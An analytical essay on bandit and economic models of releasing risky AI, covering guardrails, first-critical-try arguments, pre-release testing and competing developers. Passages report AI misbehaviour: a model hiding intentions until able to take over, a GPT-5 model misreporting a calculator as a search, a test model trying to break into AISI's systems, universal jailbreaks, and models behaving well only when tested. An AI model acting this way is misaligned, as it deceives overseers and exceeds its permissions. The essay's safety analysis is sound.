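Pitsuwan's model makes several assumptions that matter for AI. It assumes that the chance of catastrophe per use stays the same, although better safeguards could lower it and more capable systems or more skilled attackers could raise it. It also assumes that a catastrophe appears as soon as its cause does, and that people can learn only by using the technology. Pitsuwan suggests that for AI the safe option could mean not advancing its capability until society learns more about the dangers, but in the model society learns nothing while it waits. The "irreversible" catastrophe also leaves people alive to suffer it, so applying the result to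 extinction means treating the loss of future lives as the same kind of harm. Pitsuwan warns that the model can't produce numbers for policy, and the 5.7% above is not an estimate of the risk anyone should accept, but the opposite effects of patience don't depend on the particular numbers.

Pitsuwan mainly studies selfish generations that each live for two periods, decide while young, and can suffer in old age from the next generation's choice. If a generation expects its successors to take the risk anyway, it has a reason to take the benefit first. But using the technology without a catastrophe encourages successors to use it too, which is a reason to hold back. Many thresholds can therefore be stable. With the numbers above and temporary harm, they run from about 44% to 62%, a range that barely includes the planner's threshold. With irreversible harm, the first reason disappears, because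 using the technology now also harms the users in old age. But each generation still ignores harm after its own death, and Pitsuwan's formulas give stable thresholds between about 22% and 28%, four to five times the planner's 5.7%.

### The exploding bandit

If nobody can learn from an absorbing catastrophe, an agent has to recognise dangerous choices before making them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested rules for doing this in a small game they call the exploding bandit (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024).

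The game has ten arms, each with a known list of ten 0s and 1s. A hidden list of the same kind determines what the arms pay. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward varies randomly around that average. Every pull gives the agent some evidence about the hidden list, and so about the other arms. The game lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a certain limit, which makes the bandit explode. The best-paying arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

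A *guardrail* forbids any pull whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a set limit. To explain why that chance is hard to estimate, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If the committee averages its members' estimates, a majority with false theories can pull the average below the true danger. If it always follows the most worried member, the estimate is never below the true danger, but one member with an absurd theory can block every pull. They compromise by following the most worried member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

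They compared guardrails over 10,000 games. Averaging across theories prevented all explosions when the risk limit was low, but explosions were frequent at a higher limit. The compromise guardrail's performance depended heavily on how plausible a theory had to be to count. It rarely intervened under a strict standard, and explosions were common, while under a loose standard it rejected almost every pull and earned little. With standards in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

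The mathematical guarantee shows how hard this trade-off is. A theory counts if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. For 95% confidence that the guardrail never underestimates the danger, α must be below 5% of the probability that the agent initially gave the true theory. The agent began with 1,024 equally probable lists, so α would have to be below about 0.00005, which is so low that the guardrail forbids nearly everything.

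Many games still ended early when a guardrail used the true chance of an explosion but allowed pulls with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five pulls at a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion, so a limit on the risk of each choice has to account for how many choices there will be.

The agent in this game also had advantages that no AI developer has. It had the exact rule for what causes an explosion, and the truth was among the 1,024 possibilities it considered. Bengio and colleagues list what a practical guardrail would still need, including a way to define harm in ordinary language, a way to limit excessive caution, and protection against an agent that learns to exploit errors in the danger estimate. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that could serve as guardrails. The work on asking for help and the trap bandit, both described earlier,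 came later and studied related problems, though the trap in the bandit problem didn't end the run.

### Does alignment have to work on the first critical try?

The ordinary bandit argument would still work if a trial with weaker systems could reveal the danger without causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that no such trial can settle whether a superintelligence is safe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that people will face alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that are safe for humanity, "on the first critical try". He thought ordinary science could solve the problem if people had 100 years and unlimited retries.

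Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Online material for the book, which appears in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides the future into "Before" and "After". Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and the alignment then has to survive the change in conditions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

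1. At some point, AI systems will be able to kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. From then on, human survival depends on what those systems choose to do, because nobody could stop them.
3. Any experiment that people are sure to survive must use systems or conditions in which AI lacks this power.
4. Gaining this power changes the conditions so much that methods which worked before are likely to fail.
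5. If they fail, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
6. Therefore the methods have to work the first time, and they probably won't.

Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that a critical try isn't frightening in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. He thinks the real worry is that people can't do the same with AI, a claim that needs its own argument.

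Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks people can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He expects plenty of feedback about what works, as in other research. Sam Marks, in a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, similarly argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers several chances to respond.

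Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he had never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, and that the question is whether they can learn enough. NASA had experience with earlier probes, tested equipment on the ground and understood the relevant physics, but it lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a valve that leaked vapour into the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky thinks the change from today's AI to superintelligence will be far larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probe.

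He also gives a reason why tests of an AI system could mislead in a way that tests of a valve could not. Nobody can find out whether a person is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because the person can tell that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. An AI system that reasons well could likewise tell that it isn't yet able to take over, and behave well until it is. The most important test would be to give the system that ability, which nobody can do safely. Developers could try to trick a system into believing it has the ability, but a more capable system is harder to fool.

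The historical examples don't show how likely failure is. Yudkowsky also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion in 1940. A commenter on his post pointed out that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. Having one try makes failure worse, but how likely it is depends on how well people can prepare.

A calculation shows how reliably earlier, weaker systems would have to warn of a catastrophe. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic, and they use the 9% threshold from the example above. Let t be the probability that the earlier systems would have given a clear warning if the superintelligence was going to be catastrophic, and assume there are no false alarms. If no warning comes, the chance of catastrophe is (1 − t)/(2 − t), which is below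 the threshold only if t is above 90%. If people start at 20% instead, t only has to be above 60%.

Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI system would hide its intentions, which suggests that t is low. Marks argues that less capable systems would hide theirs badly, which suggests that t is high. A commenter on *A non-review* noted that a weak system might even attempt a takeover with little chance of success because it expects more powerful rivals to appear later. Such an attempt would be a valuable warning, but the commenter added that a system almost certain to succeed would still be in a new situation. Nobody has a reliable estimate of t, and several participants in the 2026 discussion agreed that the disagreement is over its value.

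People can do more than watch for warnings. In the same discussion, Marks wrote that each level of AI capability has some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. Researchers can use those systems to study alignment, strengthen society's defences and help with safety research. In the calculation, this would lower the starting probability as well as raise t. The benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the later ones. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. That would reduce a 25% risk to about 8%, just below the 9% threshold, but a 50% risk only to about 17%.

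There may also be more than one critical try, because each generation of AI could help build the next. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of getting through both is only 44%. The later risks are smaller if success at one stage teaches people how to handle the next, but they may not be if each generation brings new problems.

Better preparation can also make a try less critical. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases: a single AI system could take over alone, a group could take over by coordinating, or many systems could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time without coordinating. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever able to take over alone, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. He thinks the other two cases are harder to avoid. If people rely on some AI systems to guard against others,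 those systems may together have enough power to take over. Models would also guard poorly against one another if they tended to fail together.

If AI systems ever gain the power to take over, people will indeed have to rely on behaviour they couldn't fully test beforehand. But it doesn't follow that the attempt will probably fail. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book treats the difficulty of alignment and the events before the first superhuman system as open questions. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Even so, with the values in the example, a 10% chance of an absorbing catastrophe is already too high to justify deployment.

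### What survivors can learn from having survived

People will never find an event that killed everyone in the record of their own past. This is a problem for any method that judges an arm by its average observed reward. Suppose each pull of a risky arm gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, while the safe arm gives 0.5. The risky arm's observed average stays at exactly 1 until the catastrophe happens. An agent that relies on averages will keep pulling it, though the chance of surviving 100 pulls is only 37%.

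Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argued that this selection effect also distorts estimates of natural risks. Suppose that half of all planets with life suffer a huge asteroid impact over some long period, and that each impact has a 90% chance of wiping out life. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no impact and 50 have one but keep their life. Only 9% of the 550 planets where observers could exist have had an impact, so their inhabitants might conclude that impacts are rare when the true rate is 50%. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that nobody could observe, and the distortion is strongest for the deadliest events.

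*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against this conclusion and rejects the claim that the shadow produces a bias like survivorship bias. An investor who studies only the funds that still exist will overestimate returns, because some funds would have survived however badly most of them did. The inhabitants of a single planet, however, might not have survived, so their survival is evidence about the risk they faced.

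In the asteroid example, half of all planets suffer an impact in the dangerous world, and none do in a quiet one. Among survivors, the probability of a clean record is 91% in the dangerous world and 100% in the quiet one, so a clean record alone hardly favours either. But the probability of survival is only 55% in the dangerous world, compared with 100% in the quiet one. The probability of both surviving and having a clean record in the dangerous world is therefore 0.55 × 0.91, or 50%. An astronomer watching from a safe distance would have the same 50% chance of seeing no impact there, so inhabitants who count their own survival as evidence can draw the same conclusion as the astronomer, without correcting for the shadow.

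This reasoning assumes that one might not have survived. In a vast universe, some planets would keep their life in either case, and a person might hold that they could only have found themselves on one of those planets. Survival would then carry no information, and the shadow would remain. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but this view requires the stranger assumption. It prevents people from learning even from a narrow escape, yet someone who survives 20 rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun isn't loaded.

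If Thomas is right, years of AI releases without extinction are evidence that such releases are not extremely dangerous, but they don't rule out much smaller risks. If each release had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would survive 20 releases 82% of the time, so surviving them would barely help distinguish that risk from one of 0.1%. At the pace of early 2026, when 23 flagship models came out in six months, the same 1% risk would mean a 37% chance of extinction within a year.

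## Whether learning requires deployment

People can learn from the releases they have survived, but they may also be able to learn about the next release without making it. The bandit argument for a losing first try assumes they can't, because under bandit feedback a chooser sees only the outcome of the arm they pull and learns nothing by waiting.

In the opening example, the system had a 0.6 chance of being bad, and trying it at once was worth 3.4 over ten periods. Suppose the developer can instead spend the first period on a free test that always shows whether the system is bad. Testing gives up one period of gains if the system is good and avoids the loss if it is bad, so it is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. More generally, if a free test is as quick and revealing as a trial, nobody should deploy a system at an expected first-period loss in order to learn.

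Real tests miss some bad systems. If the test catches a bad system with probability s and never rejects a good one, testing first is worth 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × (1 − s), which is more than the 3.4 from trying the system at once when s is above two-thirds. A less reliable test is enough when a bad system would lose more. If it would lose 10 instead of 1, trying the system at once is worth −2, but testing it first has a positive value if the test catches more than 40% of bad systems.

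A forum discussion raised a similar objection to bandit models. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people will tend to stay most worried about the risks that are hardest to study, because better evidence usually turns out to be reassuring. When a commenter compared this to a bandit problem, a reply pointed out that a bandit model treats learning about a risk and working to address it as the same action, though they are often separate. The reply gave the example of two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays, and a player who never sees the payouts. The player can look up the first machine's model number, but nothing identifies the second. Research alone raises the chance of playing a machine that pays from 10% to 19%, because the player can look up the first machine and switch to the second if the first is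 worthless.

The arms in that discussion are risks that people might work on, but the objection also applies to releasing AI systems. A developer can study a system without releasing it, and can learn little from a release if nobody records what happens afterwards or measures the kind of harm that occurs.

### When only use reveals harm

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) found that if harms surface only in real use, the chance to learn about them is generally a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

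In his two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each period. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period. AI is harmful with probability m, in which case full adoption also causes damage of d per period, where d > b. The discount factor is D. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share that adopts, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance of detection. With no adoption the planner learns nothing, as in a bandit problem.

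Suppose that adoption is reversible. Full adoption in the first period has an expected payoff of b − md and shows for certain whether AI is harmful. The planner continues only if it isn't, which adds D(1 − m)b. The total is at least zero when

m ≤ (1 + D)b / (d + Db).

This is the threshold from the opening example in another form. A harmless technology gains (1 + D)b over the two periods, and a harmful one loses d − b before the planner withdraws it. Partial adoption is never best here, because whenever it is better than none, full adoption is better still.

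With b = 1, d = 4 and D = 0.9, the threshold is about 39%. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if m were below b/d, or 25%, so the chance to learn justifies taking much more risk. The formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives 61% in this example, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs in his model. At m = 50%, which is below that threshold, full adoption has an expected payoff of −0.55. One of the manuscript's limits for irreversible adoption has a similar problem, so the thresholds here come directly from the payoffs.

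If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts AI in the first period must keep using it in the second, even if it proves harmful. Let x be the share that adopts in the first period. If the planner moves to full adoption when no harm appears, the expected payoff is

(x + D)(b − md) + Dm(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody adopts, because the planner learns nothing, and also zero if everybody adopts, because the planner has no decision left to make. The best share is

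x = 1/2 + (b − md) / (2Dm(d − b)),

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. For a planner who would otherwise never adopt, the payoff at that share must also be positive. With the same numbers as before, the best shares in the first period are as follows.

| Chance that AI is harmful (m) | No learning possible | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
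| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 26% | None | All | 47% |
| 30% | None | All | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

At m = 30%, the planner should adopt AI everywhere if adoption is reversible and nowhere if it isn't. When adoption is irreversible, the share it should adopt drops abruptly from about 41% to zero as m passes 28.6%, because a very small pilot would not reassure the planner enough to expand it.

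Gans contrasts learning through deployment with "lab learning", in which researchers find a harm with a fixed probability regardless of how many people use the technology. The comparison gives four cases, and the table shows how learning changes first-period adoption in each, relative to a planner who can't learn. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt on present evidence, because m is below b/d.

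| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through deployment | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The usual bandit argument for early release belongs in the top left cell. The pessimist's case for irreversible adoption also has a limit, since in the example it disappears above 28.6%. When people learn in the lab, learning is never a reason to adopt sooner, because the research continues whether or not they adopt.

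Lab research can replace deployment as a way to learn if it is reliable enough, even in the reversible case. At m = 30%, adopting everywhere at once is worth 0.43. Waiting one period for research that would detect 75% of harmful technologies is worth about the same, and waiting is the better choice if the research is more reliable than that.

Gans doubts that laboratory studies can reveal harms that depend on how people react. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making them harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study would probably catch only the first effect. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, states that a pause is useful only if people learn about the harms while it lasts. He mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks.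 The lower thresholds in the previous section apply to catastrophes that leave nobody to learn from them.

His results also depend on detection rising in proportion to adoption. If the chance of detection is instead the square root of the share of the economy that adopts, adoption by a quarter of the economy gives a 50% chance. With irreversible adoption and m = 30%, the best first-period share is then about 25% instead of zero. A small but revealing trial can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody can undo it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. But if a harm appears only at large scale, small experiments will reveal less than his model implies.

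### When time reveals harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that people learn about a technology as time passes, no matter how few of them use it. In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be heading for a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back.

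Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster this year. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value of all the later losses. Sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and most adoption comes late, when society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

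Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. They assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that society discounts the future at 4% a year, that half of the sectors using the new technology can't abandon it after a disaster, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

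This is because faster growth increases the harm from being stuck with a damaging technology much more than it increases the loss from a short delay. Annual damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, and a few years' delay does little to reduce them. In the short run, however, a faster technology is more attractive because it soon outperforms the old one. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. But half of all sectors should have adopted the faster technology only after about 48 years, compared with about 35 for the slower one.

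This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The numbers are also illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning is their main disagreement with Gans. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use, though they accept that early adoption might also help people learn. The assumption fits a security flaw that researchers could find in a laboratory, but not the effect of ten years of AI tutoring, which nobody can observe until students have had AI tutors for ten years. In their own example of irreversibility, schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT after it had clearly harmed learning, but schools would probably have to use it for the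 harm to become clear.

### Learning by using and by waiting

Most technologies probably allow both kinds of learning, and the best plan then depends on how much each reveals. In the irreversible example with m at 30%, suppose that research catches a harmful technology with probability s during the first period, independently of what people learn by using it. If s is below about 17%, the planner should never adopt. If s is between 17% and 38%, the planner should start with partial adoption; at 20%, the best share is about 22%. If s is above 38%, research makes this trial unnecessary, and the planner should wait a period and then adopt fully if the research has found nothing.

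In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in a model where people learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass. They call the resulting problem substantially more general than a bandit problem. What the chooser knows about an arm in an ordinary bandit problem depends only on past pulls, but in this model it depends on both scale and time, which can interact. For example, some side effects might appear only after millions of people have used a system for several years, so neither a brief mass release nor a long trial with a hundred people would reveal them. Later evidence can also change the meaning of earlier evidence, as when a strange result from a small trial makes sense only after a larger one.

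In their model, a firm controls a technology that it can scale up but never back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society, because it captures a large share of the gains or bears little of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a diagnostic system in 1% of hospitals this year, and next year either raise the limit to 10% or leave it at 1%. The firm may not exceed the cap, but pays no tax or penalty if it stays within it.

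The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose for scaling the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns and however much more risk it wants to take than society does. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than to choose the pace itself. If the firm has private information and stays below the cap, it has found a reason for caution despite its greater appetite for risk, so society benefits from the caution too.

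The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a firm that expected the regulator to replace its policy might scale up differently to influence the next rule.

Neither theorem shows where to set the cap. The regulator still has to estimate the benefits and harms at each level, and how quickly evidence about them will arrive. The model also assumes that deployments cannot be withdrawn, but developers have withdrawn them several times before public release. If people can really undo a deployment, the right cap is higher.

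Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this reasoning to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. With hindsight, they think the call "seems premature", because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's immediate successors were safe enough to build. It doesn't show that a pause was unwise given the evidence available in 2023, and some harms may still come. Its signatories also asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with outside experts. The value of the pause therefore depended on how much they would have learned in six months, which nobody knows.

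### What tests reveal before release

In all these models, the case for deploying a system to learn about it gets weaker as tests catch a larger share of harmful systems. Nobody has measured that share for frontier AI. In 2026, OpenAI's tests revealed the problems that led it to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but an earlier set of tests that year missed failures that appeared only when staff began to use a model for long-running tasks. These two cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many problems both tests and early use have missed.

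Tests are good at finding some weaknesses, so a developer doesn't need to release a model to learn that a determined expert can misuse it. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time this took had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Testers can't so easily measure how many people will try to misuse a model, or how much damage they will do.

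OpenAI has studied how well it can predict ordinary misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and replaced its reply with one from the new model. They counted how often the new replies broke various rules, then made the same counts in real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use.

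OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from simulated deployment were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5. In 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI also established, after releasing GPT-5.1, that the simulation would have revealed a new kind of cheating before release, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search.

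The worst forecast for a later model, GPT-5.4, was for the same kind of cheating. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. On their main statistical measure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Most rates did stay similar, but developers most need forecasts for the rates that change substantially, and for those the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

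The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, but would happen about ten times in a hundred million real ones. Developers therefore still need to run targeted attacks and use the methods described earlier for estimating rare failures. The simulation also tests only a single reply, so it can't show how months of replies affect a user.

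Still, it weakens the assumption that people learn about an arm only by pulling it. OpenAI learned something about each new model without releasing it, but only because people had already used an older one. Outsiders can do the same less accurately. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with 100,000 public conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Changes in how people use a better model turned out to be a fairly small source of error in forecasts from old conversations. With perfectly realistic tools, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, that result comes from successive models in one series, and a model that let people do something entirely new could attract very different requests.

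Limited trials can fill some of the remaining gaps. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial. If there is a trial, the regulator would use its results to decide between public release and withdrawal. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures in roughly this way, although the company ran the trial itself.

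Tests can also expose the outside world to a system. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The models above treat research as free of risk, which is a fair approximation only if the laboratory can contain what it tests.

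### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is harmful, and that a test would catch a harmful model 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise the test. A clean result then lowers the probability of harm to about 4%. But suppose a harmful model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, and always behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 45% of harmful models, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 19%. If the chance of recognition is 90%, the probability falls only to 28%, which is above the 25% limit in Gans's example for a planner who can't learn any more. Adding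 more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

An honest model might recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so recognising a test doesn't show that a model is harmful. But testers usually can't tell an honest model from a harmful one that behaves well only during the test, because both pass.

More realistic tests are one remedy. OpenAI had GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, classify records as tests or real use. It labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones. OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, using 120,000 records of its own staff's work and a second model to imitate the agents' tools. When the second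 model had enough information about the original work, an automated judge could barely distinguish real records from simulated ones. OpenAI learned from these simulations, before releasing GPT-5.5, that it behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

This remedy works best for situations that are already common. A simulation based on past conversations will include plenty of requests for essays and code, but it won't include opportunities that earlier models lacked, such as control of a power grid.

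## One decision-maker or many: shared information and shared danger

A developer can learn about its next system by simulating the system's use or by watching what happens when a rival releases something similar. If the rival's system turns out badly, the developer finds out without running the trial itself, so shared information tends to make developers experiment too little. But some harms from a rival's release would reach the developer even if it held back, so shared danger tends to make developers experiment too much.

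### Waiting for someone else to try

In this version of the opening example, a bad system causes a one-off loss of 5. Two developers have systems of the same kind, so both are good or both are bad, and each sees what happens to the other. A developer that releases its system immediately can expect to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. A developer that waits one period while its rival goes first can expect to gain 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, because it releases its own system only if the rival's did well. Together they can expect to gain 4.6, so one of them should go first, but each would rather go second.

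If the two developers can't agree on who goes first, each has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the chance that the rival tries in the first period. Waiting is worth 3.6q + 0.6(1 − q), where 0.6 is the value of trying one period later. This equals 1, the value of trying now, when q is about 13%. If both developers reason this way, each has a 13% chance of trying in the first period, 13% in the second and 7% in the third, after which too few periods remain to justify the risk. There is a 49% chance that neither ever tries.

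Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit to many players who learn from one another. Information becomes a public good, so each player has a reason to leave the experimenting to others. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing *encouragement effect*. A player may experiment more today because good results would persuade others to experiment too, which would produce more information for everyone.

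Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved a simpler version. The safe arm pays s per period. A good risky arm pays g per period on average, in occasional lump sums, and a bad one never pays anything. A single payoff therefore proves that the arm is good, and without one the players slowly lose hope. If N players cooperate, they should keep trying until the chance that the arm is good falls to

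μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs),

where μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces lump sums. With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, one player should give up at 33%, and two cooperating players at 25%. When each of the two looks after itself and both follow the same strategy, they give up at 33%, as if each were alone. Starting from even odds, they abandon a good arm half the time, compared with a third of the time if they cooperate. The encouragement effect disappears here because a player who gets a payoff already knows everything, and has nothing to gain from persuading others to try.

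Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities testing a new drug, each of which can observe the others' patients. They also found that players do better when they share the burden of experimenting more evenly.

### Learning from other people's breakdowns

AI developers worry more about a system that fails than about one that never succeeds. Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015) studies this case and begins with the example of aircraft batteries. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries came under suspicion of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

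In their model, a bad machine breaks down at random and each breakdown costs its user h. In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down, so one breakdown anywhere tells everyone to stop. The safe machine costs s per period. If a bad machine breaks down at rate λ and the discount rate is r, N cooperating users should try the risky machine as long as the chance that it is bad is below

(r + Nλ)s / ((rh + Ns)λ).

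Suppose s = 1, h = 4, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. A user who ignored the value of learning would try the machine only if the chance that it is bad were below 25%. A single user who takes learning into account should accept up to 79%, and two who cooperate should accept up to 87.5%. By Keller and Rady's formulas, two users who each look after themselves would accept up to 81%. This is higher than for a single user because each period in which nothing goes wrong is slightly good news, which encourages the other user to try the machine. But the two still try it less than they should, and when the chance that it is bad is above 39%, each leaves some of the trying to the other.

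Each of these users is harmed only by its own breakdowns. Airbus lost nothing when a battery on a Boeing aircraft caught fire, but an AI developer could lose a great deal from a rival's catastrophe.

### When everyone bears the harm

If the harm from a bad system hits both developers, whichever of them tries it first, waiting no longer protects either one. The harm happens only once, because both would stop afterwards.

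| Loss from a bad system | Value of trying now | Value of waiting while the rival tries | Value if neither tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, to whoever tries | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 5, to both developers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7, to both developers | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

With a shared loss of 5, each developer wants to try at once, because waiting gives up a period of gains and avoids nothing. With a shared loss of 7, both would be better off if nobody tried. But a developer that expects its rival to go ahead should go ahead too, because its payoff is then −0.2 instead of the −0.6 it would get by waiting.

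Harm to outsiders can turn too little trying into too much without changing what the developers do. Suppose whoever tries a bad system loses 5, as at the start, but other people lose another 45. The developers face the same choice as before, so there is still a 51% chance that one of them tries. A trial in the first period is now worth 4 + 3.6 − 0.6 × 50 = −22.4 to everyone together, so the right number of trials is zero. In the earlier threshold formula, a developer that bears only a share a of the loss c will try whenever

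p < gN / (gN + ac).

With gN = 10 and c = 100, the right threshold is 9%, but a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss uses 50%. The generations in Pitsuwan's model make a similar mistake when they ignore harm that comes after they die.

More developers also mean more chances for one of them to misjudge a system. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If all five always make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 20%, so correlated errors help in this situation.

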